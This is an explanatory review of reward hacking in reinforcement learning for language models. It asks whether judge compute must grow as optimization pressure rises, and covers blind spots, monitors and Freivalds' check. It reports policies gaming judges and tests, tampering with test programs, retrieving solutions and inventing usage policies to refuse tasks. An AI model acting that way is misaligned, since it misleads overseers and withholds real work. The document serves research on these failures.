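# Whether judge compute must grow with policy optimization pressure to keep rewards ungameable

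## How a policy comes to exploit its judge, and what is being asked

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in the process, after the model has trained on a large body of text and imitated example answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers add this stage because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate.

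The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is whatever scores its answers. For mathematics or programming, the judge may be a program that checks a final answer or runs tests. The judge can also be a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number and trained on human comparisons of answers. More recently, developers have used ordinary language models that write out a grade, sometimes after reasoning at length.

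### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a school arithmetic problem. The policy writes a group of answers to it, each called a rollout (for a model that acts in a computer environment, a rollout is the whole sequence of actions). The judge scores every rollout, and an update then changes the policy's parameters. One common update method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and uses the result to push the probability of that answer up or down.

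Suppose the judge gives one of a group's eight rollouts a 1 and the others a 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the accepted answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and each rejected answer about −0.4. These weights don't depend on why the judge accepted the answer, so training strengthens a wrong answer just as much as it would have strengthened a right one. If all eight get the same score, every weight is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

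### Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap between them

The judge's score is a proxy reward. It stands in for something developers cannot measure at every step, such as whether a careful person would find the answer correct and useful. To learn how far the score differs from what it stands in for, researchers need a better measure, the gold reward, which they use to check the policy but not to update it.

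Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built such a setup without any human graders. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. The researchers used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against them. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This later stage is called overoptimization, and they fitted simple formulas to the whole curve. They present overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The gold reward need not fall, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe true performance as reaching a plateau or degrading once optimization passes a certain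 budget.

The same pattern appears with newer judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against language-model judges that gave scores from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. Most policies reached the full 9 from the judge they trained against, while a larger model serving as the gold judge scored them lower and lower. When the researchers switched to judges that reason before scoring, the gold score rose too. A manual check of one such policy's outputs showed why. The policy was refusing the task, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and praising its own refusal, and the gold judge rated this highly. Because the gold judge is itself only a stand-in for true quality, a rising gold score is evidence of improvement only to the extent that the gold judge can be trusted.

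Definitions of the related term "reward hacking" vary. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar formal definition to earlier work by Skalse and others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also counts cases in which the score rises and the quality of the work stays flat. It reports one from a production system, where a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The wider definition suits the question of judges better, because a policy that earns its reward through the judge's errors,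 without doing the task, has exploited the judge even if the true objective does not fall.

### A wrong answer that pays

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a simple example by accident, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, as the judge. The judge's task looked easy because it had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's reply agreed with it. But training collapsed. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them. The judge kept accepting these replies, so the training updates made them more common.

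Zhao and his co-authors then tested the judge on its own. It accepted the bare word "Solution" 90.5 percent of the time on a set of grade-school math problems. Yet its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed closely with those of human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Empty replies like this are a blind spot, meaning a set of wrong answers that the judge reliably accepts. Average agreement on ordinary answers is a poor test for blind spots, because an untrained policy rarely produces such wrong answers.

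Some judge errors do no harm. In Wahi's example, a judge adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks answers exactly as the gold reward would, and GRPO subtracts the constant anyway. Errors become dangerous when the judge scores a bad answer at least as high as a good one and the policy can reach that bad answer.

### Measuring how hard training pushes

Optimization pressure is a loose term for how hard training searches for high scores. The simplest way to measure it is to count samples or training steps. Another measure is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. This is the average, over answers from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become since the start, and it is measured in nats. If the starting policy gave a certain answer one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it every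 time, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

Developers often penalize this distance by adding a KL term to the training objective. They reason that the judge is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that stays near its starting point has less opportunity to exploit it.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest, which applies optimization pressure without any training. Gao and colleagues calculate that the best of 1,000 answers lies about 6 nats from the starting policy and the best of 60,000 about 10. This distance grows only logarithmically with n, but a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare answer that the judge misgrades.

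### Why search accumulates and scrutiny does not

The policy and the judge use compute in different ways. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, each prompt drew eight rollouts, the batch size was 1,024 and training ran for up to 1,200 steps. A run of that length produces about 1.2 million graded answers if the batch size counts answers, or 9.8 million if it counts prompts. These were modest, academic-style experiments on policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

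Suppose the starting policy hits a blind spot in the judge once in 10,000 answers. A single group of eight rollouts has less than one chance in a thousand of containing such an answer, but a million rollouts would contain about a hundred even if the policy never changed. Training can raise that number, because whenever such an answer scores higher than the rest of its group, the update makes similar answers a little more likely, and these changes accumulate. If the trick works on many prompts, as "Solution" did, learning it on one prompt also makes it more likely on others.

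The judge scores each answer once. Its budget is the compute it uses to score one answer, which depends on the size of the judge model, the length of its reasoning, the number of votes it takes and any tools it runs. A frozen judge, one that developers do not update while the policy trains, uses the same budget on the millionth answer as on the first and retains nothing from those in between. Its mistakes therefore stay the same while training continues to search for them.

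Wahi points out a limit to this argument. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so in principle it could produce any exploit, but most are so improbable that training will never sample them. Whether a particular blind spot matters depends on how often the policy produces something close to it, and on whether half-successful attempts also earn reward.

### What "judge compute must grow" could mean

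People who say that judge compute must grow can mean quite different things, and some disagreements dissolve once the meaning is fixed.

The most demanding meaning is that judging each answer takes more compute than before. For example, a judge that used to reason for 200 tokens must reason for 1,000, a larger model must replace it, or it must vote five times instead of once. This claim about the judge budget is the one at issue here.

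A weaker meaning is that judging takes a constant share of a growing total. Suppose producing an answer and learning from it takes nine units of compute and judging it takes one. With a hundred times as many rollouts, total judging compute also rises a hundredfold, but each answer still takes one unit to judge, and judging still takes a tenth of the total. This growth follows automatically from grading every rollout, and nobody disputes it. If each verdict also needed ten times the compute, judging would take up more than half of the run (10 units out of 19). Shares of that size already occur. Liu, Yu and their co-authors gave their reasoning judges four GPU nodes, as many as they gave to training the policy.

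It can also mean that the judge has to become more capable, which need not take more compute per answer. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 graded answers together with 20,000 empty openers labelled as wrong. The tuned judge accepted 0.1 percent of their trick replies on average, against 12.6 percent for the general-purpose model it started from. The training took compute once, but the model stayed the same size, so each later verdict took about as much compute as before.

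Another variant is to update the judge during the run. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10 percent older data, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. A judge updated this way may remain hard to exploit with fixed compute per answer, so evidence that frozen judges fail does not necessarily show that judges need to be larger.

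### Two senses of "ungameable"

A reward is strictly ungameable if no wrong answer, however contrived, earns as much as a right one. This standard is very hard to meet for a judge of arbitrary programs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, cites Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about program behavior for every program. The theorem rules out a judge that is right about every program. A judge can still avoid rewarding wrong programs by refusing credit to whatever it cannot confirm, but it will then reject some good work.

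In the practical sense, a reward is ungameable if, within the training that developers actually plan, the policy either doesn't find exploits or gains no reward by using them. In the same study, the Qwen Team reviewed rollouts in which an agent repaired real software and was rewarded for passing tests. The agent tampered with the test machinery in about 8 percent of rollouts, and these passed less often than rollouts overall (41 percent against 60). It retrieved a ready-made solution in about 4 percent, and these passed more often (72 percent). Training on test results would therefore tend to encourage retrieval and discourage tampering, though the agent can do both. These figures are only associations, and agents may well tamper mostly on tasks they would have failed anyway.

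A judge is practically ungameable only relative to a training plan. A judge that holds up for 1,200 steps may fail at 12,000, or against a policy that is better at finding shortcuts. Asking how fast a judge's compute budget must rise makes sense only for practical ungameability, because in the strict sense a given judge either has an exploit or has none.

### Three answers

One answer comes from the Qwen Team, who conclude that no fixed reward function can stay effective as policies become more capable, and that the judge has to develop along with them.

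A modest judge can keep up with a much larger search if checking an answer stays easier than producing it. This difference in difficulty is called the generator-verifier gap. Zhao et al. describe it as widely recognized that evaluating a response is often easier than writing one, but the Qwen Team believes this relation is reversing for coding agents.

The remaining answer is that the judge's information and the restraint of the training matter more than the judge's compute. Arunkumar and colleagues studied a task in which a model decides whether to allow an action and explains why. A judge that checked only the decision ranked faithful explanations above unfaithful ones no better than chance, with an error rate of 0.504, and more computation on the decision alone could not have told them apart.

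## The view that any fixed judge will be exploited in the end

The case for this view starts with a probability calculation. If a frozen judge accepts a fraction e of the policy's wrong answers, and each wrong answer is an independent try, the judge accepts at least one of n wrong answers with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. For a judge that errs on one wrong answer in a thousand (e = 0.001), that probability is about 9.5 percent after 100 tries, 63 percent after 1,000 and over 99.9 percent after 10,000. If developers cut the error rate to a tenth of that, the policy needs about ten times as many tries to reach the same odds. The calculation doesn't cover how much extra compute such a cut takes, but at any error rate above zero, the judge will almost certainly accept a wrong answer given enough tries.

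Training runs make many tries in a few steps. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, with 256 rollouts at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. About four in five of the models' first answers were wrong. At that rate, a judge with e = 0.001 would more likely than not accept at least one wrong answer within the first four steps.

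The calculation treats rollouts as independent, but rollouts for the same prompt resemble each other, so eight of them amount to fewer than eight independent tries. This slows the search, but new prompts keep arriving. The calculation also holds e constant, and e may well rise as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of judge errors, cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17 percent from a strong one, which makes e 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi treat the same drift during training as a hypothesis for judges that do have a reference answer.

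### How one accepted error becomes a habit

Accepted errors do harm mainly because they recur. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as a right one, so the policy produces similar answers more often. The judge accepts those too, and each acceptance reinforces the error further.

Whether the error ends up dominating depends on what it competes with. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (the initials stand for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training on automatic checks), derive the condition for an idealized case. Their frozen judge accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and training climbs smoothly, without sampling noise, toward a higher acceptance rate. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. For correct answers (G), accepted errors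 (H) and rejected answers (N), let d_G, d_H and d_N be the directions in which a change of parameters makes that kind of answer more likely. The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers then changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × [ (d_H − d_G) · (d_G − d_N) + q |d_H − d_G|² ]

The last term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors help produce more accepted errors. The term before it can have either sign, and is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers.

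In the simplest possible policy, each kind of answer has its own parameter and shares nothing with the others. The bracket then reduces to 2q − 1, so accepted errors gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of what the judge accepts. If the policy solves a problem one time in five and hits an exploit one time in a thousand, the exploit becomes rarer relative to correct answers. If it solves the problem only one time in ten thousand, the same exploit accounts for ten of every eleven accepted answers and displaces the correct ones. Real networks share parameters across problems, so an exploit learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

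Moya and his co-authors found a similar dependence on the starting point in small simulated tasks. When errors made up 10 percent of accepted answers at the start, correctness rose along with reward. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the start. They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to rewrite strings of digits, using a judge that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint fooled the judge. After 20 rounds of GRPO the judge accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. They had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and accepted errors, so the experiment shows how completely a known exploit can spread but doesn't show that training would have discovered it.

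A developer who looked only at the training record would not have noticed. Moya and his co-authors prove that no one can tell from the record whether every accepted answer is right or some are wrong, as long as the judge gives the same verdicts in both cases, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. The same limit applies to any automatic correction based only on the record, because an update that reduces errors in one case reduces correct answers in the other. This is a serious problem for a frozen judge, since acceptance close to 100 percent looks the same after success and after collapse.

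### Three properties that rarely come together

A judge with no errors could not be exploited. The Qwen Team argue in *The Verification Horizon* that developers cannot expect to build one. A judge stands in for what a person wants, and people often cannot say fully what they want until they see a result that violates it. The team describe judges by three properties: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A judge is scalable if it can score as many answers as training needs at an acceptable cost. It is faithful to the extent that its scores reflect the user's real intent. It is robust if its verdicts stay right on unusual and adversarial answers, including those a stronger policy will produce.

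The Qwen Team says most existing judges have two of the three properties. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Language-model judges are also easy to run at scale and capture more of the user's intent, but a policy that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Expert human review is faithful and robust but far too slow. These are observations about current methods, and the Qwen Team does not prove that a judge cannot have all three properties. They argue separately that reward hacking is inevitable because a policy trained on a stand-in for human intent learns to exploit the places where the two differ, so sustained optimization widens the gap between them. They picture training as a series of stages in which a judge guides the policy until the policy outgrows it, and an improved judge then makes the next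 stage possible.

Their main evidence comes from software repair. The tasks come from real changes to GitHub projects, and the reward is whether the project's tests pass. The team supplemented this reward with a quality judge and a behavior monitor. The quality judge is a language-model agent that explores each task before training and filters out bad ones, such as a task whose whole instruction was "do-while loop" but whose tests also required an unrelated operator. The behavior monitor reads the log of every rollout for signs of a shortcut, such as opening the original fix online, and triggers a penalty when it finds one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of recent rollouts, and the team adds any new recurring shortcut to the monitor's list.

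Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. In its introduction, the Qwen Team credits both the monitor and the quality filter, but these figures only compare training with and without the monitor. The team reports separate training curves for the quality filter, which show gains on two of the benchmarks and about the same performance on the third.

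These numbers are hard to interpret because the same monitor sets the penalty during training and decides afterwards which passes count as clean. The total pass rate, clean and flagged together, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, so most of the flagged passes seem to have turned into unflagged ones. Some of these are probably genuine repairs, but others could be shortcuts that the monitor does not recognize. The baseline may also be too low, because a flagged attempt counts as a failure even where the agent could have fixed the bug unaided. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robot policies, recommends scoring the rollouts a second time with a panel of judges that the policy never trained against, which would help here.

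The Qwen Team compared no monitor with a monitor that they kept updating. To show that a fixed judge stops working, they would also have needed a run with the monitor frozen at its first list of shortcuts.

### Reward hacking as an economic equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to prove a similar conclusion. They start from a model of employment that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In that model, an employer (the principal) can measure only some of the tasks an employee (the agent) does. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the employee moves effort toward those and neglects the rest. Wang and Huang treat the developer as the employer and the trained model as the employee.

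They state five axioms:

1. The quality of an answer has N dimensions, at least two, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation has only K dimensions, fewer than N.
3. The policy's behavior responds to the evaluation.
4. The policy has a limited amount of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.
5. The number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools that the policy can combine.

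The developer values dimension i with weight w_i. The policy behaves as if it gave weight λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i to a measured dimension and (1 − λ)w_i to an unmeasured one, where r_i is the judge's reward for dimension i. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the judge's score drives the policy's behavior, as opposed to goals the policy already shares with the developer. Effort has diminishing returns on every dimension.

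For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. An even split is best and gives a value of about 1.41. If the judge measures only the first dimension, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the policy's weights become 1 and 0.5. The policy then puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured dimension, and the value drops to about 1.34, a loss of 5 percent. Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind occurs for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, and they call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

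The ratio of the policy's weight to the developer's weight also predicts which way behavior will shift. If human raters cannot tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant falsehood, the reward model trained on their ratings will put too much weight on pleasing the user, and the policy will flatter. Wang and Huang suggest that developers could compute these ratios before deployment, but they run no experiments to test the predictions.

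Their other main claim is that quality has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions for an agent with T tools, where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can evaluate only five dimensions per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools and about 10 percent with 100. Keeping up would take evaluation work that grows with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable. They mean the engineering effort of designing and validating evaluations, which is different from the compute a judge uses on one answer.

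### Testing the axioms

The second axiom allows a judge that scores exactly what the developer wants, though it seems reasonable because no score can record everything about an answer. In this model, the developer's goal is a single number, the weighted sum of all the quality dimensions. A judge that output this sum would satisfy the axiom with K = 1, and a policy trained on it would divide its effort perfectly, which restores the half-and-half split in the two-dimensional example. The proof rules this judge out with an assumption that is not among the axioms, that the reward applies only to the first K dimensions.

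Wang and Huang anticipate part of this objection. They reply that a single score steers the policy in only one direction and leaves all others uncontrolled. This is true, but if that direction matches the developer's own weighted sum, movement in the other directions does not make the developer worse off. Their result therefore shows only that a judge that ignores some of what matters will distort behavior. How much a real judge ignores is an empirical question, and a larger or better-informed judge may ignore less.

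They allow an exception for formal verification, where an evaluation could in principle cover every dimension. Even there, the difficulty may only move to stating the problem correctly. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable mathematics, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous and unprovable statements.

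The tool result also has a gap. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion eventually exceeds any given level as coverage shrinks, which relies on distortion growing steadily with the uncovered share. They cite their first proposition for this, but it proves only that some distortion exists at each level of coverage. In their model, distortion can instead fall as coverage shrinks. If the example above is extended to many equally important dimensions, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5 throughout, the policy loses 5 percent of the achievable value when the judge covers half of the dimensions, 3.5 percent when it covers a tenth and 0.5 percent when it covers a hundredth, because rewarding so few dimensions diverts little effort from the rest. The conclusion does hold if the developer concentrates the reward as coverage shrinks. If the total reward weight stays equal to the total of the developer's weights,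 the losses at the same three levels of coverage are 11, 45 and 80 percent. The result needs this assumption or something like it, and Wang and Huang do not make it.

The fifth axiom also counts interactions that never take place. A rollout with 30 tool calls contains at most 435 pairs of calls, however many tools the agent could have used. A judge has to check the pairs that occurred, so its work depends more on the length of the rollout than on the number of tools available.

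Finally, the model does not include training steps, samples or judge compute, so it cannot be used to predict when an exploit will appear or how fast judge compute would have to grow. Wang and Huang come closest to addressing this when they conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to produce work that is harder to evaluate, which would make a fixed judge worse over time. They state clearly that they have not proved this.

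### Updating a judge without enlarging it

Even if every frozen judge fails in the end, each verdict does not necessarily need more compute. The Qwen Team proposes that the judge evolve along with the policy, and compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. Their monitor adds work to scoring every rollout. But adding a newly found shortcut to its list mainly requires reviewing sampled rollouts between stretches of training, and that review does not count as judge compute.

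Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li and others searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on those strings with a method that barely changes a model's size. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, the average number of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge across two datasets. But a new search found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. The judges still had blind spots, as holders of this view would expect, but fixing the known ones did not require more compute per verdict.

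Occasional outside checks can also help. In the digit experiment, Moya and his co-authors revealed whether some accepted answers were correct and used those labels to push the policy away from the errors. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter. If an audit took 20 times as much compute as an ordinary verdict, auditing a quarter of accepted answers would add at most five verdicts' worth of compute per answer, however long training went on.

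A constant rate of checking may not be enough against every exploit. Egashira and colleagues alternated a flawed judge with a perfect one. Using the perfect judge on one step in ten mostly repaired the runs in which progress had stalled, but they needed the perfect judge on every second step for the runs in which performance had collapsed. Even then, the policy usually kept the feature that triggered the flawed judge's approval and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

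### An exploit that exists may never be found

The search calculation gives the chance that a judge accepts some wrong answer. For an exploit to spread, the policy must also be able to learn what got the answer accepted. A judge that errs at random will accept many wrong answers, but they have nothing in common for the policy to learn. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors mostly slow training, although they can lower the final accuracy when the number of steps is fixed or a KL penalty constrains the policy.

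Errors with a learnable pattern do not always spread either. In one experiment they review, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. In the experiment by Li and others, the unhardened judge led to collapse on one set of mathematics problems in 5 of 10 seeds. When researchers let policies overwrite the program that tested their code, two of eight models learned to do so. One set of programming tests inflated the reward by accepting some wrong programs, but the share of wrong programs it accepted did not grow over 800 steps.

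To find what decides the outcome, Egashira and colleagues added errors to a perfect arithmetic judge. When the judge accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, though it stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code with an invented output, and the share of problems it solved fell to near zero. They then repeated the test with many three-token phrases, each of which appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the untrained model's answers. Common phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused collapse. Rarer phrases of this kind became even rarer during training and did no damage.

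The error rate e alone was a poor predictor of how training would go. One judge accepted answers close to the right number on either side, and another accepted them on one side only. The second had the lower error rate at the start, but training against it went worse, apparently because it pushed the policy steadily toward overestimates or underestimates. This is evidence against using the search calculation as a forecast, since training against two judges with the same e can turn out very differently. It is also evidence against treating a low e as a sign of safety, since a judge that looks stricter can be more dangerous.

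Defenders of the view can answer that these runs were short, and that a bias no policy exploited in a few hundred steps might be exploited in a run a hundred times as long. This is a fair reply for exploits the policy has not yet found, but a weaker one for the phrases that faded with more training. In those runs, correct answers earned the same reward as the exploit and became more frequent. The same happens with the simple policy above, where an exploit becomes less common unless it supplies more than half of the accepted answers.

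The remaining cases are those in which correct answers are scarce. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which policies tried to tamper with the program that scored them, failed, gave up for a while and later succeeded. This happened most readily when honest reward was hard to earn. By the end, one policy tampered in 99.9 percent of its rollouts and solved 1.2 percent of its problems. Developers have a reason to train on problems near the limit of what the policy can do, because the policy learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same score. On such problems, exploits compete with the fewest correct answers.

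## The view that checking stays cheaper than producing

The case against fixed judges depends on some wrong answers getting past the judge every time, so that a policy can learn to rely on them. On some tasks, no wrong answer gets past the judge every time, even if the judge uses little compute. People who expect the judge's compute budget to stay flat, or nearly flat, start from those tasks and hope to make other tasks like them.

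### Tasks that take longer to do than to check

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, while anyone can check a finished grid in moments. On other tasks this generator-verifier gap is smaller, absent or reversed. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test.

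People can widen the gap between the work of checking and the work of producing by preparing the check in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to grade any answer to a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for a program. Somebody has to write the key or the tests only once per problem, and every later rollout reuses them, so the preparation work per answer falls as training on the problem continues.

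Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is. He lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with quality, and solutions are easy to rank. The law describes how easily a policy learns. The fourth condition is the most relevant to exploitation, but a judge with a few severe blind spots can still meet it, because it requires only a close correlation.

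Another way to widen the gap is to give the judge tools that the policy lacks. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, suggest letting the judge check mathematical answers by brute force with code, while the policy has to find them by reasoning. They did not test this, and their judges only read the answers. They found that a judge need not be better than the policy at the task. GPT-4o solved 42 percent of the problems in a calculus competition and the starting policy solved 50 percent, yet training with GPT-4o as the judge raised the policy's score to 67 percent. They stopped training because of API prices while the policy was still improving, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge would have stayed reliable in a longer run.

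### A check that search cannot beat

The clearest example of a cheap and reliable check is a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the task is to multiply two n × n matrices, A and B, and the policy submits a matrix C as the product. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check works as follows:

1. Draw a random column r with n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
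2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr. Each of these multiplies a matrix by a column, which takes n² multiplications.
3. Accept C if A(Br) equals Cr.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one entry that is not zero, say the one in row i and column j. The check misses the error only if Dr is zero in every row, so in particular

d_i1 r_1 + d_i2 r_2 + … + d_in r_n = 0

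With every other entry of r fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d_ij, which is not zero, so at most one of the two values can make the sum zero. Each value has probability 1/2, so the check misses the error with probability at most 1/2. The proof assumes only that C is wrong, so the bound holds however the policy chose C.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the policy submits 51 in place of 50. The check misses the error with the columns (0, 0) and (1, 0), which multiply the wrong entry by zero, and catches it with (0, 1) and (1, 1). It therefore fails for two of the four possible columns, which is the worst case.

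The judge can repeat the check with a new random column each time and accept only if every round passes. With k rounds, the judge accepts a wrong product with probability at most 2^−k. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, the expected reward of any wrong product is also at most 2^−k, or 1/1024 for ten rounds. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, ten rounds take about 30 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the schoolbook method.

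More search doesn't raise this bound. If the policy submits a million wrong products, the judge will accept up to about a thousand of them by luck, but resubmitting one of those won't improve its odds. A developer who wanted a 99 percent chance of no false acceptance in the whole run would need 27 rounds per answer for a million wrong products and 37 for a billion, so a thousand times as much search requires only ten more rounds per answer.

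The guarantee requires the judge to draw its columns after the policy has submitted C. If a judge used the same ten columns every time, many wrong products would always pass all ten rounds, because ten equations cannot determine a row of 1,000 entries. A policy that found one of these products could keep submitting it. This judge would use the same compute as before and would almost certainly still catch nearly all ordinary mistakes.

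### Soundness and average accuracy

A judge is sound if it accepts each wrong answer with probability at most some small number ε, where the probability is over the judge's random draws. The error rate e in the search calculation is instead an average over the wrong answers that a particular policy produces.

The difference matters even when two judges have almost the same e. Ten rounds of Freivalds' check accept at most about one wrong product in 1,000. A frozen judge has about the same error rate if it always accepts one kind of wrong answer that makes up a thousandth of the total. Under Freivalds' check, a policy can earn at most about 0.001 on average from a wrong answer, but under the frozen judge it can earn 1 every time by giving the kind that judge accepts. When correct answers are scarce, this exploit can displace them. Under Freivalds' check, the average update favors correct products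 over wrong ones however scarce they are, because each correct product earns about a thousand times as much.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, compared two judges on very short programs in a language with six instructions. One judge ran each program on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs. The other was a simple statistical model, fitted to 1,000 graded programs per task, that scored programs by their length and which instructions they contained. Each judge then picked the program it scored highest from n candidates (best-of-n selection). Without selection, programs got 0.079 of the outputs right on average. When the first judge picked the best of 2,048, this rose to 0.831. The second judge's picks peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, even though the score it gave them kept rising.

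The first judge was almost certain to do well here because its count of correct outputs was also the gold reward. The drop in quality under the second judge is more informative, but the tiny setting may partly explain it. In a repeat of the experiment with about ten billion possible programs, the quality of the second judge's picks levelled off without collapsing.

A wide generator-verifier gap also doesn't make every judge reliable. Simonds and colleagues trained a policy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A short program can check a solution instantly, but they used a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model as the judge and tried four different prompts. Under three of the prompts, the policy found exploits, and the judge rejected far fewer of its wrong answers. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20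 percent over its starting point, as much as a policy trained with a program as the judge. The judge was the same model each time, so the prompt made the difference. That prompt may not hold up under longer training, since the researchers found it by trial and error and tested it only for the length of their own runs.

### Why repeated votes are not rounds

Freivalds' check guarantees that a wrong matrix product fails each round with probability at least 1/2 and that a correct one never fails. Taking the majority of five verdicts from one language model provides neither guarantee, although the verdicts do differ somewhat because the model samples its words at random.

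Suppose a judge accepts some empty reply 90 percent of the time. A majority of five votes accepts it 99.1 percent of the time, so voting makes the error more likely. Requiring ten unanimous votes lowers the empty reply's acceptance rate to 35 percent, but a correct answer that wins each vote with probability 0.95 then passes only 60 percent of the time. If the judge accepts the empty reply on every vote, adding votes does not lower its acceptance rate.

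Voting helps with errors that the judge makes only occasionally. A wrong answer that the judge accepts one time in ten passes a majority vote of five less than one percent of the time. The wrong answers that still pass are those the judge accepts consistently, and training reinforces these most because they earn the highest average reward.

### Proof checkers as rewards

Few tasks have a check as neat as Freivalds'. The closest equivalent for software is a program verifier, which checks whether a program meets a written specification on every possible input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) used two such verifiers as rewards, Dafny for programs written in its own language and Nagini for Python programs.

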